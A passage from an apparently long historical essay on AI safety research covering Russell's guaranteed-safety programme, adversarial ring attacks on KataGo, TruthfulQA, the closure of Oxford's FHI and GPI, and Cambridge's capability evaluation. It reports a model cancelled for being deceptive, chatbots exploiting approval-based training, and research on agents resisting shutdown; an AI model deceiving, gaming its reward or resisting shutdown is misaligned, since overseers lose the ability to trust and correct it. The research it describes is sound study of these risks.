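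The adversary that won 91% of its games had found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other three still used rings, with small changes of shape that make little difference to a human player. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too.

This strongly supports Russell's claim about testing. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. The defences stopped every attack that KataGo had trained against and made new ones harder at high levels of search, but each defence left KataGo open to close variants of the attacks it stopped.

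The results give much less support to Russell's alternative. Nobody knows how to prove that a strong Go program will never fall for a trick like this one. Go's exact rules and definition of winning should make proofs easy, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Nobody has built a program as strong as KataGo from parts with proven behaviour either.

### Russell on language models

Russell's view of what happens inside language models became more definite over time. In May 2023 he told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether the models could reason or had goals of their own. In a talk the next year, *AI*, Russell (2024) argued that they would have goals. People write in pursuit of their goals, and companies train models to imitate what people write. He reasoned that the simplest way to imitate someone who has goals is to have similar ones. A model might then pursue a human goal for itself,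 as when a chatbot tries to persuade a user to marry it.

That is a plausible guess, but a model might also predict what a lovesick person would write without wanting anything, much as Drexler's translation system could contain knowledge of psychology without having plans. The chatbot's behaviour fits both explanations.

Russell consistently doubted that larger language models would lead to general intelligence. In the 2024 talk he said they might be a "detour". In a podcast from February 2026, which Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026) summarises, he said, "We are stuck in a paradigm that is fundamentally impoverished". He explained that companies train circuits by adjusting the strengths of fixed connections, while programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits". A program can repeat a step as often as a problem requires. For example, a few lines of code can find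 every stone in a Go group of any shape by moving from neighbour to neighbour until none are left, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers has to approximate this.

KataGo's trouble with rings fits that explanation, although Tseng and colleagues suspected that it arose because the program had practised only against itself. The distinction between circuits and programs is also less sharp for current language models, which reason at length in writing and can write and run programs. Their achievements since February, including solutions to open problems in mathematics, make Russell's doubts about the whole approach harder to defend. His argument about safety does not depend on those doubts, because the case for guarantees gets stronger if networks nobody understands keep becoming more capable.

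His recent statements on safety repeat the older position. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he said that a system could be both superintelligent and safe, but only by "a long, narrow, difficult technology path". The next month he said that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" might not be feasible, because it "doesn't support the kinds of safety guarantees" that people require.

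In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Tests can therefore catch a serious fault before release, which is consistent with his argument, but this case doesn't show how many faults remain in the models that pass.

InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, reported that he regretted having introduced the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014. He said it had led people to think that a machine must know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. His terminology had changed more than his view, since the machine in an assistance game never has to know exactly what humans want. In November, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight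 AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported that he still wanted AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals.

In the 2024 talk he conceded that "safe is too general a property to define", because it depends on context and culture. He proposed that developers instead prove that a system will not cross certain *red lines*, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

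### Three parts of a guarantee

The fullest technical plan for such proofs was *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), written by seventeen researchers including Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

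Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller once an hour.

- World model: between doses, the patient's body clears at least 20% of the drug. If the level is now *x* and the next dose is *d*, the new level will be at most 0.8*x* + *d*.
- Specification: the level must never exceed 10.
- Verifier: it lets a dose through only if 0.8*x* + *d* ≤ 10.

If the level is now 5, at most 4 will remain in an hour, so the verifier allows any dose up to 6. If the AI system proposes 7, the verifier blocks it. A level that starts at or below 10 will therefore never exceed 10, however long the treatment lasts. The proof does not depend on any property of the AI system, so a network that nobody understands could choose the doses. The framework is more permissive than Russell's fourth step because it allows an opaque network inside a dangerous system, provided that its outputs are checked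 by something people understand.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. A patient with failing kidneys might clear just 5% of the drug an hour. If the level were 5, a permitted dose of 6 would then raise it to 10.75. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% per hour, this lower bound for the pump is 97.6% over a day, but only 49% over thirty days.

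The specification can also leave things out. A pump that never gives any painkiller satisfies this one perfectly.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. For verifiers, the scale runs from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Standard sets of tests are at level 2, and automated attempts to provoke failures are at levels 4 and 5. The paper calls for level 8 or higher, which requires a calculated limit on what the verifier might have missed.

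Interest in the approach continued. Russell spoke at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco in March 2025, and CHAI invited posters on formal verification, program synthesis and probabilistic programming for its 2026 workshop.

### A specification for an assistant

The main objection to guaranteed safety is that one number describes the pump's patient well enough, but nobody can write a comparable description for an assistant that answers questions about anything. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. Telling someone to stop taking a medicine could save one patient and kill another. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

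The paper considers two ways around the problem. Developers could require the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Or they could base the requirement on something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but a system can exploit the difference between that measure and actual harm, as the Berkeley chatbots trained on users' approval did.

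The world model for an assistant must also include a model of human behavior, which was already a weak point of assistance games. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a range of things a person might do, instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier could require safety in every case. That makes sense for a car, which can slow down enough to avoid a pedestrian who steps either way, but it works badly for a chatbot. Some user could put almost any useful information to a harmful purpose, so a verifier that allowed for every user would block most useful answers.

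"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" responds to the complaint that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a real advantage over a company's private judgment that its tests were good enough. The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker, because a system can cause harm by predicting the results of one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. An accurate model inside a neural network also doesn't help a verifier that needs a model people can inspect.

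Their better defence is to start with narrower tasks. One of their examples is a language model that translates old software from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security faults. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and contain none of the listed weaknesses. The world model needs to cover only the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Other candidates are a login system that nobody can enter without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make listed pathogens. Predicting whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous would be much harder, because the world model would have to include a lot of biology that nobody has worked out.

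Russell's red lines vary in the same way. Engineers can describe unauthorised copying, at least roughly, in terms of what a program does on a computer. Defining advice on biological weapons raises most of the same problems as the chatbot, because it depends on what words mean and what a reader can do with them.

Some of the framework's supporters have become less worried. David Dalrymple, its joint lead author and a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Bengio told *Fortune* that his outlook had also improved "by a big margin", but he credited his own new research (Goldman, 2026). Dalrymple's new estimate weakens the claim that only guarantees can prevent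 disaster, but even 5% is far above Russell's standard of one in 100 million a year.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2024, the amount of work that proofs required was a serious objection to provable safety. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software took rare specialists months. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. They proposed training a system on mathematics and computer science alone and letting it act only through a theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid steps. Russell's 2024 talk included a similar idea, the *formal oracle*, which can only choose which correct step of reasoning to take next and so cannot misstate what follows from its premises.

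AI has since become very good at proving theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof in this form, so even a dishonest AI could not pass off a false one.

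This largely removes the objection about cost, at least for software with a clear specification, because translating old programs and proving the results correct now seems to depend more on computing power than on scarce experts. It also makes another of Russell's proposals, proof-carrying code, more practical. Such software comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running it.

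But mathematicians had stated the Unique Games Conjecture precisely long before anyone proved it, whereas nobody has defined precisely what it means for an assistant to do no harm. A prover cannot supply that definition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help people write one by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases in which two of them give different answers. People would still have to decide which answer they wanted. A proof checker also cannot verify facts about the world. Lean could confirm that the pump's rule keeps the drug below 10 if the patient clears 20% an hour, but someone would still have to measure how fast the patient clears it.

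## The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford

In September 2021, researchers at FHI, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, published a test of whether language models' answers are true. CHAI's alignment papers were then still mostly about robots and reward functions. Some FHI researchers saw early that language models mattered, but the institute was already losing the staff it needed to build on their work, and it closed in April 2024. GPI, the younger institute in the same faculty, published most of its work on AI after 2022 and closed in 2025.

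### Testing whether a model tells the truth

Owain Evans of FHI wrote *TruthfulQA* (2021) with Stephanie Lin, also at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. The test has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and politics. Some people get each question wrong because of a popular misconception. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help.

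The researchers wrote questions meant to make GPT-3 give false answers, tested them on its largest version, and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it made no false claim, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful. The researchers therefore also scored whether each answer was informative.

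| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with the most helpful instructions | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| A human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

Nearly two-thirds of GPT-3's truthful answers were uninformative. The human figures come from one person, but the gap between them and GPT-3's is too wide for that to matter much.

More surprisingly, larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Pretraining can produce this effect because it rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing a certain question follow it with a myth and 30% with the truth. A small network that has learned nothing about the subject gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and its average error, −log *p*, is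 0.69. A larger network that has learned how common the myth is gives it a probability of 0.7, which lowers the error to 0.61. A network that gave the truth a probability of 0.95 would have an error of 2.11, so training would push it back towards the myth.

Lin and colleagues called such answers *imitative falsehoods*. To check that the larger models were not just confused by odd wording, they changed a few words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these versions, which supports the explanation. The researchers had picked many of the original questions because the largest GPT-3 failed them, which may partly explain why it did worse than its smaller versions. But GPT-J showed the same pattern, and they had not used it to choose questions.

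The pattern of larger models being less truthful did not last. In December 2021 DeepMind reported that its largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percentage points above chance on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, while smaller Gophers did no better than guessing. OpenAI found in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The pretrained version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved a great deal after RLHF. The original finding therefore applied to models of a certain size that had only been pretrained. The explanation for it has held up better, since the largest gains came from training that rewards something other than imitation.

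Major developers were still using the benchmark in 2024, Ough wrote in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history of FHI for the magazine *Asterisk*. In January 2025, Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right multiple-choice answer about 80% of the time without using the question. Evans and colleagues then published a version with two options per question that is harder to game.

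Lin, Hilton and Evans then studied whether a model can be trained to express its confidence in its answers. In a 2022 experiment, GPT-3 learned to attach a confidence, such as "90%", to its answers to arithmetic problems. Its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, even on problems somewhat unlike those in its training. Both projects used new methods to study language models, so this small group had changed its research direction by 2021.

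### A standard for machines that make claims

A month after the benchmark, Evans and seven co-authors published *Truthful AI*, a long paper on what people should require of AI systems that make statements. It proposes that these systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The authors preferred this to a rule against lying because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and nobody can reliably tell what a network believes. A judge can decide whether a claim was false and whether the evidence was available without knowing what the system believed.

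The paper suggests that some institutions could certify systems before release and others could rule on complaints afterwards. It argues that people could hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other, partly because one system talks to millions of users and its errors repeat. A truthful system would also help users catch subtler deception, since they could ask it whether its last answer had been misleading.

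The main danger, which the paper discusses at length, is that someone has to decide what is true. A government could use such an institution to censor machines, which would then spread the official view very efficiently. *TruthfulQA* mostly avoided this difficulty by asking about matters such as whether watermelon seeds are poisonous. An institution with legal powers would soon have to judge claims about vaccines in an election year, and the paper offers safeguards for that but no solution. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of its authors, had resigned from FHI two months before it appeared.

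### Drexler looks back at his forecast

In July 2023 Eric Drexler published a post called *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, reviewing his 2019 report, in which he had argued that AI would arrive as a collection of services. He noted that OpenAI had published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the report. He thought his abstract account of how AI would develop fitted the facts quite well, although the technology differed from what he had expected.

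Sandberg cites this review to support his claim that the 2019 report anticipated later developments, so the claim rests partly on Drexler's assessment of his own forecasts. Drexler was right that AI would take over more and more of the work of making AI. His claim that agents would not be central looked stronger in 2023, when most people used language models to get answers, than it does in late 2026, when companies sell them as agents. But it has not entirely failed, because a team of agents that split up a programming job, finish it and stop is closer to Drexler's services than to a single machine with lasting plans for the world.

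Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risks at another think tank, made a similar point about Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips. Baum told the journalist Tom Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems instead of a single one that takes over (*The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of Ough's 2025 book on people who study catastrophes). He added that the technology might change direction again and make the older ideas look correct. The growth of agents since then is a partial change in that direction.

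### Whether software could have experiences

FHI's last new programme, led by the philosopher Robert Long, studied digital minds. It examined whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that people ought to take into account, and what should follow if they could.

Bostrom had written about the ethics of digital minds since 2006. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), he and Carl Shulman considered *super-beneficiaries*, beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. A digital mind might run a thousand times faster than a brain, and its owner could copy it in seconds. Anyone who wants to maximise total well-being would then seem obliged to give such minds nearly all resources. Bostrom and Shulman did not accept that conclusion and looked for arrangements in which both humans and digital minds could do well. Their argument did not depend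 on language models.

A later paper examined real systems. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Long and seventeen others started from theories that neuroscientists use to explain consciousness in people. They rejected tests based on behaviour, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Their method has three steps:

1. Assume, as a working hypothesis, that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.
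2. Take each leading theory and list the features a system would need according to it. This gave fourteen indicators.
3. Inspect how an AI system works and check which indicators it has.

According to one theory, for instance, the brain has a *global workspace* of limited capacity, and information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and reaches many specialised parts of the brain. In a language model, each layer reads from and adds to a shared stream of numbers, which looks a little like a workspace. But the theory requires information to compete for entry, and in a language model it doesn't have to, because the stream is as wide as the layers that feed it. The authors concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

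The method depends on its working hypothesis, which many philosophers reject, and the theories disagree with one another. But it gives researchers something to check besides what a chatbot says about itself. It is also a clear case of carrying over existing ideas, since it applies theories made for brains to machines that nobody designed with brains in mind.

### How the institute ran down

FHI was limited by hiring rather than by money. Sandberg writes that Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of £13.3 million came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and that much of it remained unspent. FHI's researchers were university employees, so only the faculty could fill a post, even if a donor paid for it. Sandberg says that the faculty had few administrators to handle appointments and later stopped making them.

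The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020, late in the year according to Ough, who says that it came as a shock. The faculty sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation. The freeze hit FHI especially hard because the institute relied on short contracts. Bostrom hired new staff for two or three years so that he could take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% got an extension. This kept the institute flexible as long as it could recruit steadily. Without new hires, a staff of 40 on three-year contracts would shrink to about 12 in three years if 30% got extensions, even if nobody resigned.

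Some staff resigned, and others left in groups. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, became independent of the university in 2021. When Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, left in June 2022, FHI had as many staff as in 2017. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours.

The rules also affected technical work during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a successful project to forecast the first wave of Covid-19, and a donor offered to fund its extension to the whole world. According to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire software engineers from outside, and the extension never happened. Research on language models also needs engineers, often at short notice. Evans's group managed with few because it could test GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service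 and had a co-author at the company.

FHI's senior staff considered keeping Bostrom in charge of research while someone else took over management, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also discussed moving to the physics department, and some of them suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move. None of the plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university technician who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

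### Two accounts of the closure

In the statement it left on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty for its closure. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy", the Oxford Times reported. He pointed out that the institute was housed in the philosophy faculty although most of its researchers were no longer philosophers. Sandberg recalls that the staff measured paperwork in a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

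Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from FHI's side, because the university has said very little. It said in a statement that it regularly considers how best to organise research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. It recognised the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the reason Oxford gave him was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement, and the faculty's chair declined to comment.

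FHI's account is more credible because it includes self-criticism. In a section of the final report headed "Where we failed", Sandberg writes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in its dealings with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take what it said. He also writes that FHI kept the informal habits of a small group after it had outgrown them.

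Others were harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator before he left for Cambridge, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough lists are small, but they annoyed the people whose help FHI needed, and Bostrom spent little time maintaining good relations with them. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, so the faculty kept paying for it.

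Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, made the same criticism from inside. In his resignation letter of August 2021, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff, and had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom considered the letter well meant but said it set the institute back by about a year.

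Carla Cremer, another former member, thought the trouble went beyond administration. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was poor and perhaps harmful, because it treated AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers and neglected the institutions that produce them. She called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said it ignored warning signs. Her view of the research is hard to reconcile with the influence of *TruthfulQA* or the institute's work on pandemics, but her description of the management matches Cotton-Barratt's.

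Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, gave perhaps the fairest explanation, which is that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. While FHI was small and short of money, it had to meet the faculty's standards. Large grants with few conditions removed that need, and the institute then grew bigger than the faculty that housed it. The faculty had reason to worry about managing dozens of people outside its subject, but freezing the institute for more than three years was a harmful way to respond, because it kept FHI open without letting it work properly.

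In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him for several months, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. He says the university told him the email was not a reason for the closure, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him. The affair cost FHI goodwill, but it cannot explain the freeze, which had started more than two years earlier. A commenter in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been consulted for a review of the institute before the controversy, wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional".

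### The more conventional institute

GPI was in the same faculty as FHI and shared some of its interests, but it was much more like an ordinary academic department. Ough called it "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible". GPI published in leading philosophy and economics journals, ran twenty workshops, and trained young economists who went on to places such as Stanford and MIT. Eva Vivalt, an economist at Toronto who took leave to become its second director, described its purpose as academic research that helps decision-makers do good more effectively (Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*).

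When it closed, the Global Priorities Institute published a list that includes 34 works about AI by staff, affiliates and outside authors. The table counts a paper that appears under both philosophy and psychology only once.

| Part of the list | Works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy: risks from AI | 13 | *The Shutdown Problem* |
| Philosophy: digital minds | 9 | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* |
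| Economics | 5 | *The A.I. Dilemma* |
| Psychology | 7 | *Reluctance To Harm AI* |

Only one of the 34 papers is dated before 2023, and none mentions language models in its title. In at least one of them, however, general models such as GPT-4o did better than most psychologists at predicting which answers on personality questionnaires correlate. GPI thus moved towards AI as language models spread, but its philosophers mostly studied the abstract agents of the older theory.

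Some of them found faults in that theory. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales, who had worked on *Truthful AI*, rejected the argument that a capable system must act as if it maximised expected utility because otherwise a trader could drain its resources. He added that understanding why the argument fails helps in modelling advanced systems. His colleague David Thorstad disputed theorems that others had used to show that AI would seek power. Thorstad also argued against the idea that self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth, since good ideas get harder to find. AI now does a growing share of AI research, which puts his argument about growth to a harder test.

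Elliott Thornley studied how to build an agent that pursues its goals well but does not interfere with its own shutdown, the problem behind Berkeley's off-switch game. He proved that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. His proposed solution drops one of these conditions, that the agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between a shorter life and a longer one. This is different from thinking them equally good. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music usually still cannot if one of them pays £1 more, whereas someone who thought them exactly equal would choose the one with the extra pound. An agent that similarly cannot rank a shorter life against a longer one has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

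Thornley and four colleagues tried to train such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that makes the run last longer. Its reward is the share of the available coins it collects, reduced each time it picks a length it has picked before. In a simplified version where each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent that collects every coin in four long runs earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. With two short runs and two long ones, it earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. The trained agents learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing the length almost at random.

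This avoids a weakness of the Berkeley approach, in which a machine defers to people only while it still has something to learn about what they want. But an agent choosing at random between long and short runs on a grid is weak evidence that a capable agent would leave a real off switch alone, and the experiment did not use a language model.

The economists asked how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones, a GPI affiliate at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of human extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. The best time to stop is when another year's growth adds less than 1% to the value of being alive. That time depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same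 amount of well-being, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

These results assume that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. The model shows that two people who agree on the danger and the benefits can still reach opposite conclusions about whether to go ahead, but it does not estimate the actual risk.

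GPI's work on digital minds partly continued FHI's. Butlin joined GPI and, with Long and others, wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). It argued that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of soon being conscious or having interests of their own, and that companies should start assessing their systems for both. GPI's psychologists surveyed experts and the public about the same possibility. The research programme continued at Oxford for only about fifteen months after FHI closed.

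GPI closed at the end of July 2025. In its closing statement, it said that other researchers would continue its work but gave no reason for closing. Money may have played a part, but the public record does not show that it did. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £2,065,000 for GPI's running costs sometime after August 2022, and later recommended two more grants worth £2,395,000 together. Ough's book, published in 2025, still described GPI as the institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI's conventional habits probably did help it avoid FHI's quarrels.

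### Whether language models played a part

The trouble at FHI began before language models were important. Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened in 2018. In 2019 the staff brainstormed what might destroy the institute, and many suggested administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze. The freeze began some months after GPT-3's release, but neither the university nor anyone from FHI has connected the two.

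Oxford also remained interested in the subject. Within four months of closing FHI, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, with entirely new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI. The faculty would be unlikely to start a lab on such a similar topic if it considered FHI's work outdated. The new lab also suggests that the official explanation, that Oxford could not manage FHI, reflected a judgment about that institute more than about AI research in general.

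Language models may have affected the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) indirectly by giving its staff other places to work. FHI observed in its closing statement that leading AI companies, governments and charities now pursue topics that once had trouble finding a place in a single philosophy department. FHI had to pay its staff on Oxford's scale and, after 2020, could offer few of them a future there. Without the hiring freeze, some would surely still have left for better-paid work on language models, but FHI could have replaced them.

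Even a healthy FHI might not have made language models its main subject. Evans's group was a small part of an institute that also worked on pandemics, ethics and the far future. Bostrom spent the institute's last years working on digital minds and on a book about life after AI has solved most human problems. In 2024 he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking about AI.

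## From animal-cognition tests to language-model evaluation at Cambridge

While the two Oxford institutes were winding down, researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre were turning to language models. Their programme, Kinds of Intelligence, had begun by comparing the minds of animals, children and machines. By 2025 they had a method for inferring a language model's abilities from its answers to thousands of test questions and predicting which new questions it would get right.

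The programme started from a problem in animal psychology. In 1882 the naturalist George Romanes described a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with its hind legs. The cat might have understood the latch, imitated people, or found the right movements by trial and error. Changing the latch would help test this, since a cat that understood latches could probably open the new one, while a cat that had learned a sequence of movements probably could not. Kozzy Voudouris, a member of the programme, retells the story in a blog post and argues that psychologists' methods also suit AI systems, which the programme treats as "another kingdom of species".

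### Virtual arenas

In 2019 the programme ran a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. One of its organisers was José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from the Polytechnic University of Valencia who is now Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre. In each task, an agent in a small, walled, simulated arena earned reward by reaching balls that stood for food. The organisers adapted the tasks from experiments on animals and on children too young to talk. They kept the tasks secret, so entrants could train their agents in arenas of their own design but not on the test.

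One kind of task tests whether an agent behaves as if objects still exist when it cannot see them. A ball of food rolls across the arena and disappears behind a wall. An agent that keeps track of the ball goes to look behind the wall, but one that has learned only to approach visible food no longer has a target.

The agents found food in simple arenas but failed many of the harder tasks. Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to children aged 6 to 10. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were clearly better at going round obstacles and finding hidden food. Both groups did badly at using tools.

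These agents resembled the machines in most alignment theory of the time because their designers had trained them to collect reward. A language model could not enter the competition. In 2024, members of the programme connected newer models, which accept images as well as text, to the same arenas. The models solved some of the tasks without extra training, but children did better. By then, most of the group's work on language models used written questions.

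### From scores to abilities

The US defence agency DARPA funded the next project, RECOG-AI, which ran from 2021 to 2023. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*, the project aimed to provide a framework and benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) for measuring what AI systems can do. Animal-AI had already given the group a large collection of tasks, and in these years the researchers worked on how to infer the underlying abilities from the results.

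Voudouris explains the idea with self-driving cars that engineers test on straighter and more winding roads, in clear weather and in fog. Suppose two cars complete these shares of their test drives:

| Conditions | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, straight road | 95% | 95% |
| Clear, winding road | 90% | 30% |
| Foggy, straight road | 30% | 90% |
| Foggy, winding road | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

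The averages are the same, but car A cannot handle fog and car B cannot handle bends. Someone who lives in a flat, foggy region should buy car B. The averages would also change if the engineers tested more often in fog, although neither car would be better or worse.

John Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls the average a measure of performance and the skill with fog or bends a capability. Burden, who now co-directs the programme, argues that people evaluate a system to predict how it will behave later, and that an average predicts little unless the later conditions match those of the test. In 2023 Burden and colleagues published a statistical method for estimating capabilities. It begins with a wide range of possible values for each capability and narrows the range as results come in. The method was laborious because experts had to model each kind of task and record how difficult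 every test item was in each respect.

By this time some of the researchers were already studying language models. Hernández-Orallo published a paper in 2021 on whether language models prefer simple explanations, and another in early 2022, with Burden and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on how useful and safe a language model is when ordinary people write its instructions. Both came out before ChatGPT, so its success cannot explain the group's interest.

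The group also had reason to think its methods suited the new systems. In one experiment that Voudouris describes, researchers gave language models a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several models correctly answered that a person who had read the label but not looked inside would expect chocolate. Some researchers took this as a sign that the models could reason about beliefs. But when another researcher changed the story to make the bag transparent, the models still answered chocolate. Adding blank spaces to the text could also change their answers. Like Romanes's cat, the models had done something clever in one situation, and researchers had to change the situation to find out how much they had understood.

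Hernández-Orallo applied the same standard to his own publications. He and several hundred others co-wrote BIG-bench, a very large collection of language-model tests. Its title refers to measuring capabilities, but he comments on his website that "we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title!"

### Rating the questions

The group addressed this problem most fully with a method called ADeLe. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied it to 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). In ADeLe, a language model, rather than experts, rates how much of each ability a test item requires.

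The method has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as paying attention, understanding text, logical reasoning, working with quantities, and modelling what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any particular ability:

- *Atypicality* is how unusual the item is. A model may have memorised the answer to a common question during pretraining.
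- *Volume* is based on how long a competent person would need. Ten easy sums that all have to be right are harder than one, but they require no more mathematical ability.

The researchers also record how hard each question's answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%, because a random guess is wrong three times out of four.

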